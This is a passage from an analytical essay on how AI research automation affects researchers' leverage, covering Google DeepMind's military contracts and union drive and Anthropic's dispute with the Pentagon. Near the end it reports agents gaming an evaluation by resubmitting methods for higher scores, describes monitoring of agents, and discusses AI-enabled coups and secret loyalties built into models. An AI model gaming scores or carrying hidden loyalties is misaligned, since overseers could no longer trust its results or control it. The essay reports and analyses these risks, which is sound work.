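| Secrecy | Criminal law, with penalties up to death | Mainly confidentiality contracts and trade-secret law |
| Strikes | Contractors' staff could strike, but a court could stop them | Lawful over working conditions, doubtful over military contracts |
| Personal wealth | Usually a salary | Often shares worth millions of dollars |
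| Whom to persuade | The Commission, the president and Congress | Company managers, and then the same kinds of officials |

In March 1948 the Truman administration got a court order to prevent a strike by skilled tradesmen at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, even though they worked for a contractor, the Carbide and Carbon Chemicals Corporation, rather than for the government. This was the first use of the emergency powers in the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947. The Act is still in force, and a president could try to use it against a strike that stopped much of the AI industry, although an order lasts at most 80 days and cannot stop individuals from resigning.

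AI researchers can take their skills to a competitor, but not always quickly. TechRider.ro's *Google plătește unii angajați din domeniul AI să nu facă nimic* (2025) relays a 2025 Business Insider report that Google DeepMind was barring some British staff from joining competitors for up to a year, and paying some of them to wait. A researcher loses a good deal of current knowledge in a year away, much as a physicist did after losing a clearance. California law voids most noncompete clauses, so researchers in San Francisco are freer to move.

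Moving to a competitor also helps less if that competitor does the same military work. Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* reports that by May 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all agreed to Pentagon contracts comparable to Google's.

### Google's departure from military AI and its return

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, the Pentagon drone contract, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published a promise not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

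The protest led Google to leave Maven in 2019, but the project continued with other contractors, and the US military has reportedly used it for targeting in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Google's staff were hard to replace, but the Pentagon had little trouble replacing Google itself. Google also gave up little by dropping the contract, which was a tiny part of its revenue.

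Google removed its promise on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful" purpose. Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* cites a report by The Information on the terms. The agreements that Google and other companies signed exclude domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but give the companies no right to veto the government's decisions. Google would also struggle to know whether the Pentagon was keeping to the terms, because it can see little of what happens on a classified network.

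About 600 employees signed a petition against the classified work, far fewer than had protested in 2018. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, resigned in June. According to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*, he later wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign such a deal.

Since Maven, Google's rivals had begun signing similar contracts, and Google had become harsher with protesters. In April 2024 it fired about 28 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon have with the Israeli government. Campaigners put the total at about 50. Google said the people it fired had disrupted its offices. The workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board that the firings were retaliation. HR News found no public outcome of that complaint.

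The staff may also have changed their minds. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who campaigned against military contracts, said many colleagues accepted that the West had to defend itself against Russia and China. It is hard to tell how many of those who did not sign in 2026 agreed with the contract and how many feared for their jobs.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 the managers of a frontier AI company, rather than its staff, refused the government's terms. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of how this began and sets out facts that neither side disputed.

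American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that the lawmakers who wrote surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor switch it off.

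On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none would ever hold a veto over it. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", which would exclude it from defence work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions.

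The first threat implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential, but both were attempts to deny Anthropic leverage. Anthropic's refusal would not matter if the Pentagon could replace Claude. If it could not, it might still be able to use the law to force Anthropic to comply.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with six months to phase them out. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. On 3 March he formally designated it a risk under two laws.

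Contract talks continued after the ban. Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael had been exchanging draft language since December, and just after the ban the Pentagon told Anthropic that "we are very close here". The two sides did not reach a deal, but by August the government was discussing work with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model. Officials evidently still wanted the company's technology, which suggests that Hegseth's other vendors were imperfect substitutes.

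Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got opposite results.

| Date | California district court | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| March–April | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks the ban on 26 March | Judges refuse on 8 April to suspend the designation |
| August–September | Lin rules for Anthropic on 27 August, finding unlawful retaliation for its public criticism | Judges uphold the designation by two to one on 25 September |

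The two courts read their laws differently on motive. Lin held that the law before her required something like an intent to sabotage, which nobody had shown. The appeals court's majority held that the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, required only a reasonable concern about risk. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not dispute Lin's reading of her law. The dissenting judge thought both laws required malice.

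The majority cited occasions when Claude had refused requests at one agency, and worried that a model might stop working during a military operation. Thayer (2026) defends the government on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of a product the armed forces rely on. This is a reasonable concern about buying Claude, but a much weaker justification for the order Lin struck down, in which Hegseth told contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic, even for work unrelated to the military.

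Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Seventeen former national security officials have also asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling lets any administration punish a company that "falls out of favor" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

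Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). No court has tested that figure, and the company still went public in November. Anthropic kept both its restrictions, but the Pentagon has mostly stopped buying from it and got the terms it wanted from Anthropic's competitors.

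Employees had a smaller part in the dispute. Amodei ran the negotiations and had long publicly argued for such limits, so the refusal is better evidence of his views than of staff pressure. On 13 March, a group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Google signed its own classified contract the following month.

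### The union drive at Google DeepMind

DeepMind staff in London began organising in February 2025, after Google dropped its promise on weapons. In May 2026 they asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. They wanted Google to stop supplying AI to the American and Israeli militaries, restore its promise, create an independent ethics body and give each employee the right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

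Organisers reported that 98% voted in favour, but only CWU members at DeepMind took part. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize".

After talks on voluntary recognition failed, the unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that can order a ballot and require an employer to recognise a union. WIRED saw the application, and Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026) summarises WIRED's report. The CWU's John Chadfield accused managers of treating the talks as an "administrative box-ticking exercise". DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and had listened to employees on both sides.

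WIRED reported that roughly 1,000 staff, in product-focused roles, were eligible. Steinhorn gives 1,200, which seems to cover the whole London office. WIRED's figure is probably more reliable, because its reporter had read the application. As of 1 December, the ballot had not yet taken place.

DeepMind's organisers may not win recognition. In November, workers at Rockstar Games, another employer of well-paid British software staff, rejected it by 1,163 votes to 381, according to Engadget's *Workers at GTA 6 studio Rockstar Games vote overwhelmingly against union recognition*. But Rockstar's union had campaigned mainly on pay and job protection, and DeepMind's organisers may do better or worse with an ethical cause.

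According to employees who spoke to Steinhorn, DeepMind argues that a union could negotiate over issues like hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts the company accepts. British law partly supports this argument. When the committee imposes recognition, the employer has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays unless it agrees to more. A strike mainly about foreign policy might also fall outside the legal protection for strikes. The union could therefore win its ballot without gaining the right to bargain over the issue that led people to join.

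Even a right to refuse projects might have little effect, because the Pentagon is buying Gemini, a general model that many teams improve for ordinary customers. An employee could decline a military project and still improve the model the military uses. To deal with this, organisers have discussed a "research strike", in which staff would keep working but avoid anything likely to improve Gemini much. Managers might find it hard to tell such a strike from a run of bad ideas, which would make it difficult to punish but also difficult to use as a threat.

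Liguori, whose work on using AI to route electricity through power grids had little to do with weapons, decided that staying was not enough. After Google announced the Pentagon contract in April, she stopped working for a time by using sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October and told colleagues in a letter to "Stay Human". She said afterwards, "We should have gone on strike this year."

Her resignation helped to change the employment contracts, though not the military ones. Some DeepMind researchers in Britain had signed a clause that barred them for life from criticising the company. In one respect this was stricter than the Atomic Energy Act, which left former weapons designers free to criticise government policy as long as they gave away no secrets.

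Andreas Kirsch, a senior researcher, formally objected to the clause in September, but nothing changed. He too resigned over military work. On 21 October he published the clause, and Liguori described it to the BBC the same day. Nine days later a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce it against people who left. By 3 November Google had removed the lifetime restriction for new recruits, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Steinhorn writes that the company is now looking to amend existing contracts.

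The complaint failed inside the company but largely succeeded after two people left and went public. Google gave up little, however, because parts of the clause were probably unenforceable already. British law voids any contract term that stops workers from making protected disclosures about crimes or dangers to health and safety.

### What states can do to privately employed researchers

Governments have used only some of their powers over AI companies and their staff.

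| Means | Already used | Possible |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic and made "any lawful use" a condition of its AI contracts | Refusing to buy from companies that employ particular critics |
| Compulsory orders | President Biden's administration used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their models; Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic | Ordering a company to supply a model; stopping a large strike |
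| Secrecy and export law | Ordinary secrecy rules for classified contracts | Classifying AI research, or requiring licences before foreign colleagues can see it |
| Immigration | A $100,000 fee on many new skilled-worker visas from 2025, for all industries | Refusing or cancelling the visas of researchers who speak out |
| Vetting | Clearances for classified work | Clearances for everyone who trains frontier models |
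| Travel limits | China has reportedly told leading AI researchers to avoid the United States | Formal bans on leaving the country |

In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had advised AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States, and The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. These measures are closer to the Soviet Union's treatment of Kapitsa and the American treatment of Qian than anything Washington has done to AI researchers so far is.

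The government can use the Defense Production Act to make a company fulfil a contract, but not to keep a researcher in the job. This limit matters for leverage because the government might obtain an existing model under the Act and still depend on willing researchers to build the next one.

General vetting of AI researchers would bring AI closest to the position of nuclear weapons in the 1950s, because officials could then end a researcher's career at every frontier company at once. But it would also shrink the pool of researchers, since many are foreign citizens, who can rarely get an American clearance, and those who passed would be harder to replace. Vetting can also be slow for such a fast-moving industry. Anthropic's clearance to handle top-secret projects took 18 months.

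### A shield or a second master

Private employment arguably protects scientists because a company can fight the government in ways a lone scientist cannot. When Condon's enemies kept reopening his loyalty case, he had to answer every charge himself. Anthropic had expensive lawyers, other customers and enough money to wait, and the government sanctioned the company instead of individual researchers. An Anthropic employee in 2026 could say they opposed autonomous weapons and keep a well-paid job.

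The opposing argument is that a private employer is a second authority over researchers, with its own reasons to keep them quiet. Google's employees faced managers who wanted the Pentagon contract as well as a government that wanted the technology, and some had signed away their right to criticise the company. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October shows that a company can also remove people without government pressure.

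Which argument is right depends largely on whether researchers agree with their managers. Anthropic's staff were protected in taking a position that Amodei shared, while Turner, Kirsch and Liguori had no such protection at Google and left. An AI researcher can at least look for a company with different policies, which a weapons designer could not do. But the Pentagon has narrowed that choice by asking all its AI suppliers for the same terms.

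A private employer can also shield its scientists only as long as it can afford to. The maximum value of Anthropic's two-year Pentagon agreement was little more than the company's daily revenue by the autumn of 2026. Anthropic could afford to lose the agreement, but the wider sanctions threatened far more of its business. A company that relied on the government for much of its income, or needed a federal licence to train its models, would have found it much harder to refuse.

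## Measurements and forecasts of AI research automation

Researchers have leverage over an employer only while it needs people to do the research. By autumn 2026 AI systems were doing much of the daily work at the frontier companies, though people still seemed to supply most of the judgement. Many of the figures on this come from the companies themselves.

### What the companies report

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.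 More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the starting point at 1% in March.

Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to produce the ratings. Those models might overrate the work of other models, and the records probably miss decisions that people made in conversation. The result also depends on how one divides research into tasks. Epoch AI lists over sixty tasks and calls the list a first attempt that may have left some out. Anthropic has promised to admit outside evaluators, who may eventually be able to check the ratings.

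OpenAI had announced eleven days earlier that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent might spend a day on something a person would have finished in an hour or never tried.

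OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But someone had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, but this may understate their role in planning, because planning takes fewer words than programming.

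Both companies had mixed motives for publishing these figures, since rapid automation impresses investors but also supports the case for regulation. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules at about the same time.

### Where agents succeed and fail

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could manage a whole research project. It took the main questions from two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model's data have changed. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 of model use and rented processors for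 experiments. Those researchers then reviewed the agent's results as they would a conference submission.

Reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done the engineering almost unaided, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty rented machines. Nine of the study's eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

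The agents did much worse at deciding what to do. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. But when the team repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in much the same ways, so the problem was probably not limited to one model.

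Agents did far better when they had a score to improve. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested agents on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Teams of five agents, also running on Opus 4.8, tried to correct ten known faults in small language models, such as inventing facts or agreeing with users' mistakes. Each agent had up to 48 hours to propose a training method, try it for about half an hour, see the score and try again.

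For seven of the faults, 28 experienced safety researchers also proposed methods, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

The comparison favours the agents, because each human idea got only one attempt while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150, and the researchers may not have been the strongest in their field. But the difference in cost is hard to dismiss. An agent used about $4 of model time an hour, not counting processors, while the study paid its human researchers $150 an hour. Many of the campaigners of 2026 were safety researchers, and agents can already do this part of their work cheaply.

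The two studies are compatible because only Chen and colleagues gave their agents something to measure. How quickly companies can do without researchers therefore depends on how much of frontier research consists of improving measurable scores, which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they do not know. They plan to repeat their experiment with newer models, which may do better. In October 2026, David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI asked whether AI could automate AI research and answered "Not yet."

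### How much faster research has become

Anthropic was using agents heavily by August, and its risk report that month described its research as significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). An outside estimate from earlier in the year, *My picture of the present in AI*, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 in January.

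People find it hard to judge how much AI speeds up their work. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and its framing. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them by 19%. The tools have since improved a great deal, but people may still misjudge their own speed.

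Automating much of a project can speed it up only modestly, because the rest still takes as long as before. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If agents do half of a project instantly, the project goes only twice as fast. If the 26% of Anthropic's work that Claude leads had taken no time, and nothing else had changed, research would have gone about 1.35 times as fast. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* warns that if many bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speed-up in the automated parts would do little for overall progress.

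In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues doubt that benchmarks reflect real automation and propose tracking other measures, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital, including computers, rather than people. This share would show how companies choose to spend their own money. But it would be an imperfect guide to researchers' leverage, because computing was already Anthropic's largest expense in 2025, even as top researchers' pay was soaring.

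### A smaller quorum and a bigger prize

In the bargaining model, automation lowers the quorum, but it may also raise the project's value because the same people can build a better AI system sooner. The table shows the combined effect for a pool of 1,000 researchers and a project initially worth 100.

| Situation | Quorum | Project's value | Researchers' joint share | Researchers' total | Refusals that would stop the project |
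|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 300 | 100 | 30% | 30 | 701 |
| Quorum halves | 150 | 100 | 15% | 15 | 851 |
| Quorum halves, value triples | 150 | 300 | 15% | 45 | 851 |
| Quorum falls to 15, value triples | 15 | 300 | 1.5% | 4.5 | 986 |

If the quorum halves and the value triples, the researchers' total rises from 30 to 45, but the number of people they need to stop the project also rises, from 701 to 851. Partial automation can make researchers richer while making it harder for them to block the project.

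### The last steps that need people

Suppose choosing the experiments is one of ten equally long steps in a project. If agents do the other nine almost instantly, the person who chooses can finish ten projects in the time that one used to take. An hour of that person's absence then delays ten times as much work. This leverage disappears when agents learn to choose experiments too.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review similarly became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code. Reviewers may not keep their advantage for long, because engineers with less code to write can become reviewers, and companies have most reason to automate whatever is slowing them down. Researchers with the kind of judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found missing in agents may keep theirs longer, because such judgement is hard to measure and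 therefore hard to train.

Even these researchers would lose their computing budgets and access to any unreleased models by leaving. By August, one in ten people in OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $7,000 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. In 2023 OpenAI's staff could have continued their work at Microsoft. If Anthropic's staff had walked out in August 2026, the company would have kept the roughly 30,000 agents working at any one time on its main internal platform.

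A company can also move its computing power to other work if researchers refuse to work on one model. In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the workloads it analysed, the number of processors allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% over the following week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. A refusal limited to one model may therefore harm a company less than its spending on computing for that model would suggest. A general walkout would be more damaging, because few people would be left to redirect the work.

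### How agents codify researchers' skill

Working with agents also makes researchers write down more of what they know. A weapons designer tried to put his judgement into a textbook and failed. An AI researcher who delegates work to agents has to instruct them and correct their mistakes, and the company can log both. When the researcher rescues a half-finished task, the log records a little of their judgement. The company could then give these logs to later agents or train new models on them.

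OpenAI has seen its staff rely less on their colleagues' knowledge. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Questions in one of the main internal help channels also declined. OpenAI links these changes to AI agents' skill at troubleshooting, though it describes some of the evidence as anecdotal.

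Agents can also use written records to learn from one another. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the agents kept memory files and posted their results and code to a shared forum. They closed 23% of the gap between the original model's behaviour and a perfect score, compared with 17% without the forum. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference is only suggestive.

However, written rules do not always pass on a skill. Kirgis and colleagues knew from trial runs that agents committed to an approach too early, but when they told the agents to explore for longer, the agents still cut their exploration short. Agents might learn more from a log of an expert's corrections than from a rule, although an expert who recognises a bad idea immediately may leave little in the log to learn from.

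### Forecasts and their conditions

OpenAI aims to have an "automated AI researcher" working under human supervision by March 2028. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a better than 60% chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028.

Clark's newsletter, Import AI (2026), cites, among other evidence, METR's estimates of the longest tasks that AI systems can complete half the time, measured by the time a skilled person would need. That length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026. For Clark's forecast to come true, progress would have to continue and extend to research that nobody can easily score. A system that succeeds half the time would also need someone or something to notice its failures.

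In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027 and the best AI researchers later that year. The scenario depends on companies using each generation of AI to speed up work on the next. The pauses and delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show that safety problems can interrupt this process.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls fully autonomous AI development possible but not inevitable. According to The Decoder, the company describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps because energy or chips run short. In the second, AI makes people vastly more productive, but they stay in charge. In the third, AI systems develop their own successors. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because it sees no sign of progress levelling off.

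Researchers have given much later dates in surveys. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites a 2023 survey of almost 3,000 AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance that AI could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2047. AI research could be automated much sooner, since "every job" includes work very unlike it. One of the survey's forecasts already looks too cautious. According to the survey, AI might be able to download and fine-tune an open language model by itself as soon as 2028, but the agents Chen and colleagues studied were training such models in 2026.

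### When a walkout would stop mattering

A walkout would give researchers no leverage once the people who stayed could train the next model on time. About nine in ten OpenAI employees threatened to leave in 2023, and it is hard to imagine a larger share walking out. If a company needed only a tenth of its researchers, it could still train its next model after a walkout of that size.

The high estimate for a company with no time to hire replacements was a pool of 636 researchers and a quorum of 375. The quorum would therefore have to halve roughly two and a half times, to about 64. If the halvings start at the end of 2026, the date it reaches that level depends on how long each one takes.

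| Scenario | Time for the quorum to halve | Date it reaches 64 | What would have to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 6 months | March 2028 | OpenAI meets its target, and the new system needs only a few dozen supervisors |
| Middle | 2 years | Early 2032 | Agents soon take over nearly all the engineering but acquire research judgement slowly |
| Slow | 8 years | 2047 | Agents stay poor at open-ended research, or chips and energy run short |

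The fast rate is set to match OpenAI's target and the slow rate to match the 2023 survey, while the middle rate is a guess. The middle date seems most plausible, because agents could already do most of the engineering in 2026 but were still poor at choosing what to study. But two small studies cannot justify much confidence in any date.

The quorum might also rise before it falls. Companies have so far needed more people as their models became more complicated, and OpenAI was still planning to expand in 2026. But a company with time to recruit from its rivals could withstand a walkout sooner than the table suggests.

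### Rulers who no longer need willing experts

The loss of researchers' leverage could matter well beyond AI companies. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, argues that people who seize power have needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers and officials, who could refuse. A head of state or company executive whose AI systems could do the same work would no longer need that cooperation. The paper also warns that someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems, or that a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself.

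Even partial automation could reduce scientists' political leverage. The Decoder reports that in one future Anthropic considers possible, companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. A ruler who needs only 100 experts, rather than 10,000, no longer has to employ any who disagree with him. Anthropic names authoritarian surveillance as a risk of this future.

Weapons scientists have been a weaker check on governments than this argument might suggest. The bomb projects continued without Rotblat and Kapitsa because enough other people were willing to work on them. An AI workforce would remove a more important check in activities that have needed very large numbers of willing people, such as policing and surveillance.

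A ruler with an AI workforce would still depend on data centres, electricity and chips. OpenAI expects computing to become a more important limit on research as other bottlenecks ease. This dependence gives leverage to chipmakers and power companies, but little to researchers. A government can also seize a data centre, but it cannot take a skill from someone who refuses to use it.

Trust is another constraint. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research done by AI could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. A ruler might face the same problem with a weapon designed by AI, and would want experts who could tell him whether it worked. President Clinton needed the laboratory directors for a similar reason. Cheating by AI agents makes the problem worse, and Chen and colleagues caught it on 39 of 1,601 attempts,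 mostly when agents resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Yet checking usually takes fewer people than doing the work, and a reckless ruler might not check at all.

Some decisions also need an accountable person. At OpenAI, people still decide which results to pursue and whether to release a model, and a law could require a named official to approve such decisions. That official could refuse, but the employer could appoint someone more willing to approve them. Human oversight may also involve very few people. Each week, Anthropic's monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to a person. Transformer points out that companies have a strong incentive to remove people from the process, because the first to automate research could gain a decisive advantage.

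AI systems might refuse to help too. Claude has already turned down some requests from a government agency. If a ruler depended on one model, its refusal could matter more than a single scientist's, because every copy might refuse at once.

Whoever trains a model can change what it refuses to do. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 correct the behaviour of an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Similar methods could probably make a model more obedient to a ruler. AI refusals would therefore be a dependable check on a ruler only if the ruler could not retrain or replace the model.
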